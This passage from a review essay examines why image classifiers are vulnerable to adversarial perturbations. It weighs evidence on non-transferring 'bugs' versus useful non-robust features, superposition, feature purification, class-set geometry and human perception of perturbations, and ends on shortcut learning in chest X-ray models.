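Neither experiment estimates how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this in January 2026 by scoring how strongly four retrained copies of the attacked network respond to a perturbation. They call perturbations with scores near 0 "adversarial bugs".

They attacked a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and scored the perturbations that changed its answer. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, 64.3% of these perturbations scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the budget most often used for CIFAR-10. At that budget, PGD almost always found perturbations that the copies also responded to. The share also fell for a network trained on photographs of house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

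The cutoff of 0.10 is arbitrary, and lowering it to 0.01 reduces the share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%. The shares at small budgets are also probably too high, because the score can count a slight change to a real feature as a bug. An attack with a small budget succeeds mainly on images that the network was already unsure about, where such a change may be enough to alter its answer. The four copies may respond to the same feature but be more confident about the image, so their average output hardly changes and the score is low.

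For an adversarially trained network, the change from bugs to features came at much larger budgets. The share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10 was 36.6% at 8/255, 24.5% at 16/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. The standard network's share at 8/255 was 0.2%, but far more attacks succeeded against it, since its robust accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects a network against bugs as well as making its features more robust.

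They also found a way to reduce the bugs alone. Around a bug, the attacked network's loss for the target class forms a narrow dip, so that a small further change to the image takes it out of the dip. This is probably why the crops, flips and colour changes mentioned earlier undid most of the non-transferring perturbations, and 85.7% of those images went back to their original class. The researchers therefore tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It had these effects on CIFAR-10:

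| L∞ budget | Robust accuracy, standard | Scores below 0.10, standard | Robust accuracy, SAM | Scores below 0.10, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

SAM more than halved the share of likely bugs at the three smaller budgets, but it noticeably improved robust accuracy only at the smallest. Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation had to be to alter the features that the copies shared. The average L2 length was 0.38 for both the standard and SAM networks, and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one, so SAM had removed many of the bugs but left the non-robust features as fragile as before.

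This result is the best support so far for the main claim in the 2019 team's reply. When an attacker with a budget of 5/255 can no longer use a bug, they can nearly always use a feature instead. The result also suggests bugs matter most for very small perturbations, where removing them raised robust accuracy by 12.6 percentage points.

### Are bugs rare, or does PGD seldom find them?

The 0.2% at a budget of 8/255 describes only the perturbations that PGD returns, not all those that would work. At 3/255, nearly all attacks on the standard network succeeded, and 39.6% of the successful ones scored below 0.10, so PGD found a likely bug for roughly 36% of all test images. Those perturbations are also allowed at 8/255 and would still fool the network, but PGD no longer returns them because it can lower the loss further by altering features.

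Nakkiran's results support the same conclusion. His search found perturbations that fooled the original network on about 99% of the images but rarely fooled a new network. Almost every image therefore has at least one bug within these perturbation budgets. He concluded that bugs are abundant and that standard PGD finds features because of how it searches.

Crawford and colleagues suggest that this preference arises because, during training, predictive patterns most influence how the loss depends on the image, so the gradient mostly points towards them. Nakkiran describes the gradient as a mixture of a component that follows such patterns and a random component specific to the network. An ordinary PGD perturbation would then usually contain some of both. This would explain why a new network can learn a good deal from perturbations that still fail to transfer about half the time, as Nakkiran's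 did under his L∞ budget.

Nobody in this exchange measured what fraction of successful perturbations within a budget are bugs. The narrow dips suggest that each bug occupies only a small region, so there could be bugs near almost every image even if they make up a tiny share of successful perturbations.

Bugs are most useful to an attacker with full access to the network, who can search for them directly. An attacker who cannot inspect the network and has to develop perturbations on a substitute gains little from bugs, because they seldom transfer. Random crops and colour changes may not be a reliable defence. Crawford and colleagues applied them only after computing the perturbations, and an attacker who expected these changes could look for perturbations that survive them.

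## Does the vulnerability lie in the data or in how networks represent it?

Ordinary attacks at the usual perturbation budgets mostly alter patterns that predict the label, but this doesn't explain why such small changes affect a network so much. The patterns might be faint in the photographs, so that any classifier using them would be easy to fool. Or they might be easy to flip because of how networks store and combine them, in which case a different network could use the same information safely. A robust network has to give up information if the weakness is in the data, but if it is in the representation, better training or a better design might remove it with little loss of information.

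### Attacks computed before training

The data explanation gets its best support from attacks that need no trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe used the neural tangent kernel, Θ, the fixed function that compares pairs of images and describes an extremely wide network. If such a network trains to the end with a squared-error loss, its average output for an image x is

f(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

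Here X is the set of training images and Y their labels. The first factor measures how similar x is to each training image, and the second corrects for similarities among the training images. An attacker can differentiate this formula with respect to x and compute a perturbation before anyone has trained a network.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested the kernel's perturbations on wide two-layer networks trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 cars and aeroplanes. These perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as ones computed from the networks' own weights, and both eventually brought robust accuracy to 0%. The data and the architecture were therefore enough to predict the weakness of these networks, which did not depend on their particular random starting weights.

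The formula also splits into the kernel's features, one for each eigenvector vᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · Θ(x, X)ᵀvᵢ · (vᵢᵀY)

Some leading features were recognisable. One seemed to follow an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. But many of the first 100 features classified held-out images better than chance, failed under attack and looked like noise to people.

The factor 1/λᵢ suggests why they fail. A small eigenvalue means that the images vary little along that feature, so the classifier has to amplify the variation to use it, and it amplifies an attacker's changes as well. For the linear kernel, which multiplies two images value by value and adds up the results, the effect of an L2 attack relative to the feature's natural variation is proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a feature with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller is ten times easier to move. This is Goh's formula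 for linear features in another form. It would explain why the robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, although the kernels of real architectures are not linear.

The kernel depends on the architecture, so these results reflect both the architecture and the data, and architectures with similar leading features could share a weakness. A fixed kernel may also be more limited than a trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe could not get a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust using only a kernel's robust features, although adversarial training produces such classifiers from the same photographs.

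Adversarial training seems to work by changing the network's features. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a convolutional network during training on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training, the kernel changed more in the first few passes through the data than it did under standard training, then almost stopped changing. It also came to depend more on its 20 largest eigenvalues. So the fragility of a fixed kernel does not show that every accurate classifier trained on those images must be fragile. Nakkiran's experiment with mislabelled squares also showed that a network can fail even when the data contain no fragile patterns.

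### Three features in two dimensions

In the superposition explanation, the weakness lies in the network, which represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. This works well when the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then try to recover the list:

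h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are three features and two neurons, with b = 0. The network can represent the features as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two arrows is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5, so the network recovers feature 1 as

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

If only feature 1 is present, the input is (1, 0, 0). The network recovers 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for the other two, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output equals the input. As long as only one feature is present at a time, two neurons can store all three without error.

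An attacker can produce a combination of feature values that normal inputs do not contain. If the attacker starts from (0, 0, 0) and lowers features 2 and 3 by 0.2 each, the network's output for feature 1 rises to 0.2, even though feature 1 is still 0.

With an L2 budget of ε, the best attack on feature 1 follows the direction (1, −0.5, −0.5). It can change the value before ReLU by ε × √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 1.22ε, compared with ε if the features did not overlap. The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.2 and the best L2 attack changes the value by about 2.24ε. Under an L∞ budget, where the attacker can shift all 100 features by ε at once, the change can reach about 21ε.

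Squaring the two L2 effects gives 1.5 and 5 (in units of ε²), which equal the numbers of features per dimension, 3/2 and 100/20. This fits experiments by Elhage and colleagues, who trained toy networks on increasingly sparse data and attacked them with L2 perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension.

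More data would not fix this weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse inputs even with unlimited training examples. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that superposition would also explain why robust networks perform worse, since they would have to represent fewer features. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

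### Tests on toy networks and a ResNet-18

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis took up the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy networks stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons. They varied the sparsity of the data across 30 networks and found that vulnerability generally increased with superposition. Vulnerability dipped where the networks switched to storing pairs of features as opposite directions along one dimension.

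Gorton and Lewis then trained the toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones, and in one comparison the average overlap between features was about half as large. But they were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the total.

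For a real image classifier, they could test only one direction, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in such a network:

| Network | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network | Sparser data, which increases superposition | Higher vulnerability |
| Toy network | Adversarial training | Less superposition |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Adversarial training | Signs of less superposition |

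The signs come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild the classifier's internal activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make this harder, because there are more features to capture. Gorton and Lewis compared four ResNet-18s, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Autoencoders using the same number of dictionary entries rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

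Superposition predicts this result, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for it. But activity that varied along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlapped. The result would therefore also fit a network that had only become less sensitive to fine detail.

They also counted how many dictionary entries were active under attack. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 entries on average, PGD images 351, and images from a one-step attack 128. This could mean that PGD exploits many overlapping features, but an autoencoder might also need more entries to describe any unfamiliar input. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

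### Objections to the superposition account

The toy experiments that vary sparsity may not separate the effect of superposition from the effect of the number of features. Sparser data makes a network both store more features and overlap them more, and an attacker might benefit from having more features to alter even if none overlapped. In the toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, the classifier is fragile because it adds up 10,000 separate weak coordinates.

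Image classifiers add up many features, which can make them more vulnerable even if the features don't overlap. A link between the number of features and vulnerability in a classifier would therefore not show that overlap is responsible. This is a smaller problem for networks that reproduce their input. Without overlap, each recovered value depends on only one feature, so an L2 attack of a given size adds the same total squared error however many features the network stores. Adversarial training of the toy networks changed superposition without changing the data, but it may also have increased robustness in other ways.

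Another objection is that the measure of features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons, depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight in one layer of a ReLU classifier without bias terms would quadruple the measure without changing the classifier's answers or how its features are arranged. The toy networks avoid this problem because they use the same weights to compress and recover the input, so rescaling the weights would spoil the output. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on scale, and it broadly agrees with the overall one. The measure is therefore sound in the toy experiments but does not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

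Evidence from real architectures is harder to interpret. If narrow layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones with similar accuracy and the same number of parameters. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. One reply is that superposition depends on the ratio of features to neurons across the whole network, which need not differ between the two designs. The counterargument is that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron if it passes on the same information about an image.

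That is true, but the two designs may not pass on the same information at each layer, and information per neuron is not the same as overlap between features. Measuring superposition directly in the networks would settle the matter. Until someone does, the finding is only weak evidence against the superposition account.

### Does adversarial training drop features or clean them?

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks, but did not explain why. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Adam Elimadi proposes that adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

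Elimadi tested this on toy networks of the same size, using 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels. At the two sparsest levels, the standard network kept all 100.

The design makes this outcome likely. At the sparsest level, an average input contains about three strong features with values close to 6, so its length is between 9 and 10. The attack budget is a tenth of the average length, or nearly 1, while a weak feature is at most 0.2. An attack can therefore swamp any weak feature. The network also loses very little by dropping one, because its values are small. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training had already led to more dropped features. The experiment shows that his mechanism can work, but it would be more informative if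 the weak features were useful to the network.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, conclude instead that adversarial training mostly keeps a network's features and removes a small contaminant from each. They assume that each image combines about k patterns from a list of d, plus noise, where k is much smaller than d. They also assume that the label depends on a weighted sum that includes all d patterns. Because the patterns are orthogonal, the network could represent them without overlap.

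They prove that standard training of a two-layer network produces many neurons of roughly this form:

neuron's weights ≈ one pattern + (k/d) × (weighted sum of all the other patterns)

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. It has little effect on ordinary images, since each contains only a few of the patterns. But an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, such a perturbation affects the mixture √d times as much as an ordinary image of the same length, where d is the number of patterns, or 100 times as much with 10,000 patterns.

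The mixture arises because each step of gradient descent adds whatever direction currently correlates with the label. The weighted sum of all the patterns always correlates slightly with the label, so a small amount of that sum builds up in each neuron. Training on ordinary images does little to remove it.

In this setting, the network classifies new images almost perfectly but has almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights. A single perturbation direction for each label fools networks with different starting weights, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Adversarial training makes the network robust while changing its weights only slightly. The robust network classifies the original images equally well, so standard training could in principle have found it.

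Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that the neural tangent kernel of their network cannot be robust here, even to L∞ perturbations much smaller than those the trained network withstands. Their data is artificial, but the result shows that a fixed kernel can be fragile on data that a trained network handles robustly. This weakens the inference that the vulnerability of Tsilivis and Kempe's kernels comes from the data.

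As a check on real images, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%, while most neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction. This supports the idea that adversarial training makes small corrections, although similar weights do not prove that the removed parts were dense mixtures. Standard accuracy was above 80% before adversarial training and above 65% after it. If it fell as much as those figures suggest, adversarial training also removed something useful or did some other harm that the theory does not account for.

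The two theories could both be partly right, since a network might clean its strong features and drop its weak ones. Elimadi's networks are trained adversarially from scratch and have to reproduce every input value, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li begin adversarial training with a network that has already had standard training and only has to predict a label. A test on one real classifier would have to check which features disappear and which become cleaner during adversarial training.

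### How much of image space each class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe the weakness without assuming any particular features. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a given class with at least 90% confidence, including images in which a person would recognise nothing. If this set spreads through most of image space, almost any photograph will be close to some image in it.

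To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to increase the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction in CIFAR-10 pixel space.

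| Network | Samples for a class | Real photographs of a class | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | about 3,060 | about 10 | 3,072 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | over 130,000 | about 20 | 150,528 |
| CLIP at full resolution | over 135,000 | about 20 | 150,528 |

The researchers tested CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, using captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" instead of classes. A caption of random letters gave about the same ratio as a real one. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. A few classes in the most robust networks had ratios near 100, and their samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

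The sampling method explains part of this pattern. Random noise already varies equally in every direction. If a tiny change makes a fragile network 90% confident, the finished sample is still almost the original noise, so its ratio must be close to the maximum. A robust network needs larger changes, which can give the sample more structure. The ratio therefore partly measures how easy the network is to fool.

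The comparison with people is also uneven. People still see a cat in a cat photograph with faint noise added, so the images they would accept as cats vary in far more directions than real photographs of cats do. A fairer comparison would sample from the images people accept, although this would be much harder.

Salvatore and colleagues also use a simple geometric model to argue that dimension causes the vulnerability. They treat the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, and estimate its squared distance from a random image as

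(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

For CIFAR-10, the first term falls from about 510 when d is 10 to 2 when d is 3,060. But in the simulation with ellipsoids of realistic size, the total squared distance was still about 50 at full dimension, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits only about 3. In this model, high dimension brings the set closer, but not close enough for an ordinary attack to reach.

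They argue that non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation, because robust networks compress the entire set rather than just ignoring certain features. But ignoring many faint patterns could have the same effect. The network would need stronger evidence before classifying noise as a cat, so the sampling would have to change the noise more, and the samples would vary in fewer directions. The measurements therefore don't show whether the vulnerability comes from useful features or from errors of the network.

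### Can a feature be useful and still be fragile because of the network?

The permuted-target experiment constrains explanations that attribute the vulnerability to how networks represent data. If perturbations only disturbed unrelated features that overlap with those of the target class, a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn the unrelated features and fail on ordinary photographs.

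Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on perturbations works because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful computations. For this explanation to hold, the computations must also be useful for the target class. The three-feature example shows how they could be. The best L2 attack on feature 1 follows (1, −0.5, −0.5), so it changes feature 1 more than any other feature. That change accounts for two-thirds of the perturbation's squared length, or a fifth with 100 features in 20 dimensions. If feature 1 helps identify frogs, the perturbation adds some real evidence of a frog, which a new network could learn from. The overlaps make the attacked network respond to that evidence too strongly.

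A new network could also learn from dense mixtures. The direction the attacker uses correlates slightly with the true label on ordinary images, so it is a useful non-robust feature under the 2019 definition. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that the 2019 experiment worked in a similar way, by adding the mixtures to the training images. But their robust network classifies almost perfectly without the mixtures, so removing them need not reduce accuracy.

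The network explanations are therefore compatible with the finding that perturbations contain useful features, but they conflict with the stronger claim that a network must give up useful information to become robust. In the toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, any network that relies on the average of the weak coordinates is vulnerable, however it represents that average. If the vulnerability comes from overlapping features or dense mixtures instead, a network could remove the excess sensitivity and keep the predictive pattern, although separating overlapping features might require more neurons.

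Experiments that change only the data or only the network's representation would help show how much each contributes to the vulnerability. Standard training on the robust-feature dataset, which changes the data, gives a network some robustness. The missing experiment is to reduce overlap in an image classifier's representations without adversarial training, then measure its standard and robust accuracy on the original photographs.

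## Are these features really invisible to people?

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans". If they are right, networks use evidence in photographs that people cannot use, and making a network robust means teaching it to ignore that evidence. But "invisible" could mean that people do not notice a perturbation, that they cannot tell what it depicts even when someone magnifies it, or that their vision does not respond to it. These are different claims, since a viewer may notice grain in a photograph without seeing anything in it, and a change too faint to notice may still affect a judgement.

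Whether people notice a perturbation depends largely on its size. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) used an L∞ budget of 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and people could see the perturbations on a computer screen. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman et al., 2023) used budgets as small as 2/255, less than 1% of each pixel's range.

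A standard perturbation usually looks like coloured noise when magnified. This is the main reason to think that people cannot interpret these perturbations, but a fragment of a familiar pattern could also look like noise.

### Fragments of visible patterns

Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise. A network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, for example. The texture is good evidence of a dog, but it is small enough for an attacker to imitate with a slight perturbation, unlike the shape of a whole dog. Springer and his colleagues call such features "entangled" with robust ones. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to artefacts, which are predictive patterns in a dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

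If they are right, a perturbation towards "dog" is a faint version of something visible. It looks like noise because it contains scraps of nose and fur without the arrangement that makes a dog recognisable. This would also help explain Park and colleagues' finding that networks learn most from perturbations computed separately for each image, since the scraps would have to fit what is already in the picture.

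Springer and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on non-robust features and testing them on robust ones:

1. They trained ResNet-50s on random-target and permuted-target versions of CIFAR-10.
2. They rebuilt the test images to keep only robust features, using the 2019 procedure that Li and colleagues also used to match the responses of an adversarially trained network.
3. They tested the ResNet-50s from step 1 on the rebuilt images.

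In the toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong coordinate is separate from the weak ones. A classifier that had learned only the weak ones would have to guess on data where only the strong one carried information. So if the two datasets separate robust features from non-robust ones, a network that does better than guessing on the rebuilt images must have learned something that both kinds of feature share.

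The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, on images rebuilt with an adversarially trained network (L2 budget 0.5), and on images rebuilt with a standard network for comparison:

| Training | Ordinary images | Rebuilt, robust network | Rebuilt, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 86.5% | 9.9% |
| Random-target set | 46.8% | 23.4% | 38.8% |
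| Permuted-target set | 21.9% | 14.3% | 31.8% |

Guessing would give 10%. Leakage could explain the 23.4% for random targets, since Goh's classifier reached 23.5% on ordinary images using robust features alone. The permuted-target set is the stricter test, and the network trained on it scored between 11.1% and 14.3% across four robust test sets, made with networks trained at different budgets. Springer and colleagues treat this result as a lower bound on the effect of entanglement.

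The margin is small, and a visible cue could also produce it. With the 2019 permuted-target set, a network that could only tell animals from vehicles would score about 16%. If Springer and colleagues permuted the classes in a similar way, their network could have scored 14.3% without any entanglement.

The effect was larger on ImageNet-9, a set of nine animal classes. The network trained on permuted targets scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the robust images, compared with 11% for guessing among equally common classes. But the rebuilt images separated robust and non-robust features much less cleanly. An adversarially trained network scored 51.7% on images rebuilt with a robust network and 44.1% on images rebuilt with a standard one, although the second set should have contained little that it could use. The experiments therefore give some evidence that at least some non-robust features share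 patterns with robust ones, but they do not show that most do.

Another result suggests that networks have more in common in the features that are more visible to people. A standard network scored 58.3% on images rebuilt with another standard network, but 79.9% on images rebuilt with one trained adversarially at a tiny L2 budget of 1/16. Targeted perturbations computed for similarly robust networks also transferred to standard networks far better than those computed for a standard network.

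If the features are entangled, a robust network could still use dogs' noses as evidence, but it would have to stop treating a trace of nose-like texture as enough. It would therefore lose information in pictures that contain only a trace, such as a photograph of a dog mostly hidden behind a fence.

### What the separated features look like

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to separate a network's robust features from its non-robust ones and visualise both. Their information bottleneck adds random noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer, which limits how much information passes through. For each image, they look for noise levels that hide as much information as possible while still letting the network reach the right answer. Channels that tolerate a lot of noise count as robust, and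 the rest count as non-robust.

Kim and colleagues then visualised the features by adjusting an image until it strongly activated the chosen channels. For attacked images, the visualisations from the non-robust channels resembled the class that the network had wrongly chosen. The non-robust channels alone gave that same wrong class for 93.4% of successful PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. They concluded that, contrary to the 2019 paper, non-robust features have a meaning that people can recognise.

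Their method makes this outcome more likely in several ways. They mainly studied adversarially trained networks, whose gradients people tend to find easier to recognise. The drawing technique penalises high image frequencies, which removes much of the fine detail that standard networks can learn from. The sorting uses each image's correct label, which is probably why the robust channels alone classified 99.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 79.7% for the whole network. If the method picks out the channels that favour the right answer, the remaining ones will tend to favour a wrong one. The drawings show that some fragile channels respond to recognisable things, but they are weak evidence about the patterns PGD exploits in a standard network.

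### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Researchers can test people directly, but they cannot compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to an image. An attack on people is therefore always a transfer attack, computed on neural networks in the hope that human vision is sensitive to the same changes.

To make their perturbations more likely to affect people, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. Their 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen and saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black and white patterns. They then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Such a short exposure causes mistakes even on clean images, which makes small effects easier to detect. It also leaves the brain little time to use feedback from later stages of visual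 processing, and the attacked networks had no such feedback.

Participants made more mistakes on the perturbed images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues later reanalysed these data and estimated that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The upside-down version controls for the amount of noise, but a perturbation that lines up with the picture could still hide an important edge more effectively. When a separate group of 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rate was still 13.5% on perturbed images, compared with 8.9% on the controls, so part of the original effect may come from hiding the animal.

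Another condition avoids this problem because neither available answer was right. Elsayed and colleagues might show participants an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only hid the aeroplane, participants would have no reason to prefer "dog", but they chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. The perturbations in this condition were slightly larger, at 40/255.

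### Choosing between two perturbed images

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and capped perturbations at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. In online experiments, participants saw two perturbed versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The perturbations came from an attack on six networks at once and also had to work when the image was rotated, shifted or rescaled.

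| The two versions | Participants | Choices above 50%, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards and away from the photograph's own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, and with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last comparison is the most informative. Participants might see two versions of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to pick the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. They tended to pick the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about. A simple preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain this, because it would have led them to choose the same version under both questions.

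The effect grew with the budget, but it was detectable even at 2/255, where participants' responses in the omelette type of test matched the attack 52% of the time. Responses from a network that the attack had not used matched it 85.3% of the time. If every response either follows the perturbation or is a random guess, people followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and the network followed it on about 71%.

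Even this comparison understates the difference, because someone who is forced to choose and picks the slightly more cat-like omelette still sees an omelette. When participants had to classify single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, whereas a standard network can classify a perturbed pig as an airliner with near-total confidence. The experiments are therefore evidence that human vision responds at least slightly to the perturbations, but they do not show that people are vulnerable in the way networks are.

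People have also tried to guess how networks would label more unusual images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported reliable agreement between people and networks on pictures that included television static and collages of features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and found near-chance agreement after controlling the choice of images and answers. Most of these images were not faint perturbations of photographs, so the dispute has little bearing on the 52%.

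### Do people respond to the non-robust part?

Human vision did not learn from ImageNet labels and is not a copy of any network, so a perturbation that pushes people towards the attacker's class is hard to explain as a fault that networks happen to share. Shared architecture is also an unlikely explanation. Networks built on self-attention compare distant parts of an image directly and resemble the visual system less than convolutional networks do, yet their perturbations had at least as strong an effect on people. Veerabadran and colleagues asked 396 people to compare the two kinds of perturbation directly, and the participants chose the one from self-attention networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Those perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely.

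This supports the view that perturbations carry information about the target class, but that information might not be in the non-robust features. PGD also changes robust features slightly, and a small change to a visible edge or outline could be enough to alter 2% of choices. The human experiments had no equivalent of the permuted-target set to rule this out.

How visible the features are to people also depends on the attack. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. The perturbed cat looked more dog-like when the attack targeted more networks at once. We would expect this if larger groups of networks share mainly the more visible patterns. The human results apply to perturbations that work on many networks, so we can't infer from them whether people respond to Nakkiran's non-transferring ones.

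*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain scans to build models of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, basing some models on standard networks and others on robust ones. Most of the perturbations it used had been too faint for people to notice in a pilot experiment. It concludes mainly that the perturbations followed brain-like directions in the models based on robust networks but not in those based on standard ones. This fits the idea that standard networks rely partly on patterns that matter little to people, although the evidence comes from models of brain responses, not from scans of people looking at perturbed images.

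### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that a network's reliance on non-robust features limits how well people can explain its decisions. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network actually used, and meaningful if a person can understand it. If a standard network relies on non-robust features that people cannot understand, a faithful explanation cannot be fully meaningful. Better explanation methods would not solve this, so developers would have to change how the network is trained.

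The argument is valid, but the evidence for its second premise is mixed. If entanglement is common, a faithful explanation could be that a network mistook a dog for a frog because the dog's fur had a trace of frog-like texture. People would understand that cue and only find it strange that the network gave it so much weight. The human experiments show that a perturbation can bias people's choices, but they don't show that anyone can say what the pattern is.

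The drawings by Kim and colleagues do not refute the claim either. Their technique comes from a 2017 article on feature visualization, which the 2019 paper cites as an example of a method that hides predictive features by imposing human expectations on the picture. A recognisable drawing made this way could be a faithful picture of the feature, or it could show only the part that fits those expectations.

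Unfiltered explanations have the opposite problem. Mouton and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted class, for a CT slice of a right kidney. The map for an adversarially trained network concentrated on relevant anatomy and hardly changed when they perturbed the slice. The map for a standard network looked almost like noise and changed a lot. They argue that doctors would probably trust a model less if it relied on such features, but might still prefer it if it were more accurate. This is only one example, so it can't show how typical the difference is. A noisy map also doesn't prove that the underlying features are meaningless, because it shows where the score is sensitive, not what pattern the network has detected.

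Even if people could understand every feature separately, a short explanation might still be impossible. When a classifier adds up 10,000 weak cues, like the one in the toy dataset, no small set of cues explains its answer. Listing them all would be accurate but of little use to a reader, and listing only the ten strongest would leave out nearly everything that determined the answer.

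## Can a feature generalise to test data and still be spurious?

A pattern that people cannot see may still be worth using if it keeps predicting the right answer wherever developers use the network. The 2019 experiments do not test whether such patterns do, because their test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Developers usually collect one set of images and split it at random into training and test sets, so any quirk in how they collected the images appears in both.

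### The metal token

In a well-known example, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan. It could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from each hospital's rate of the disease, using little information about the lungs.

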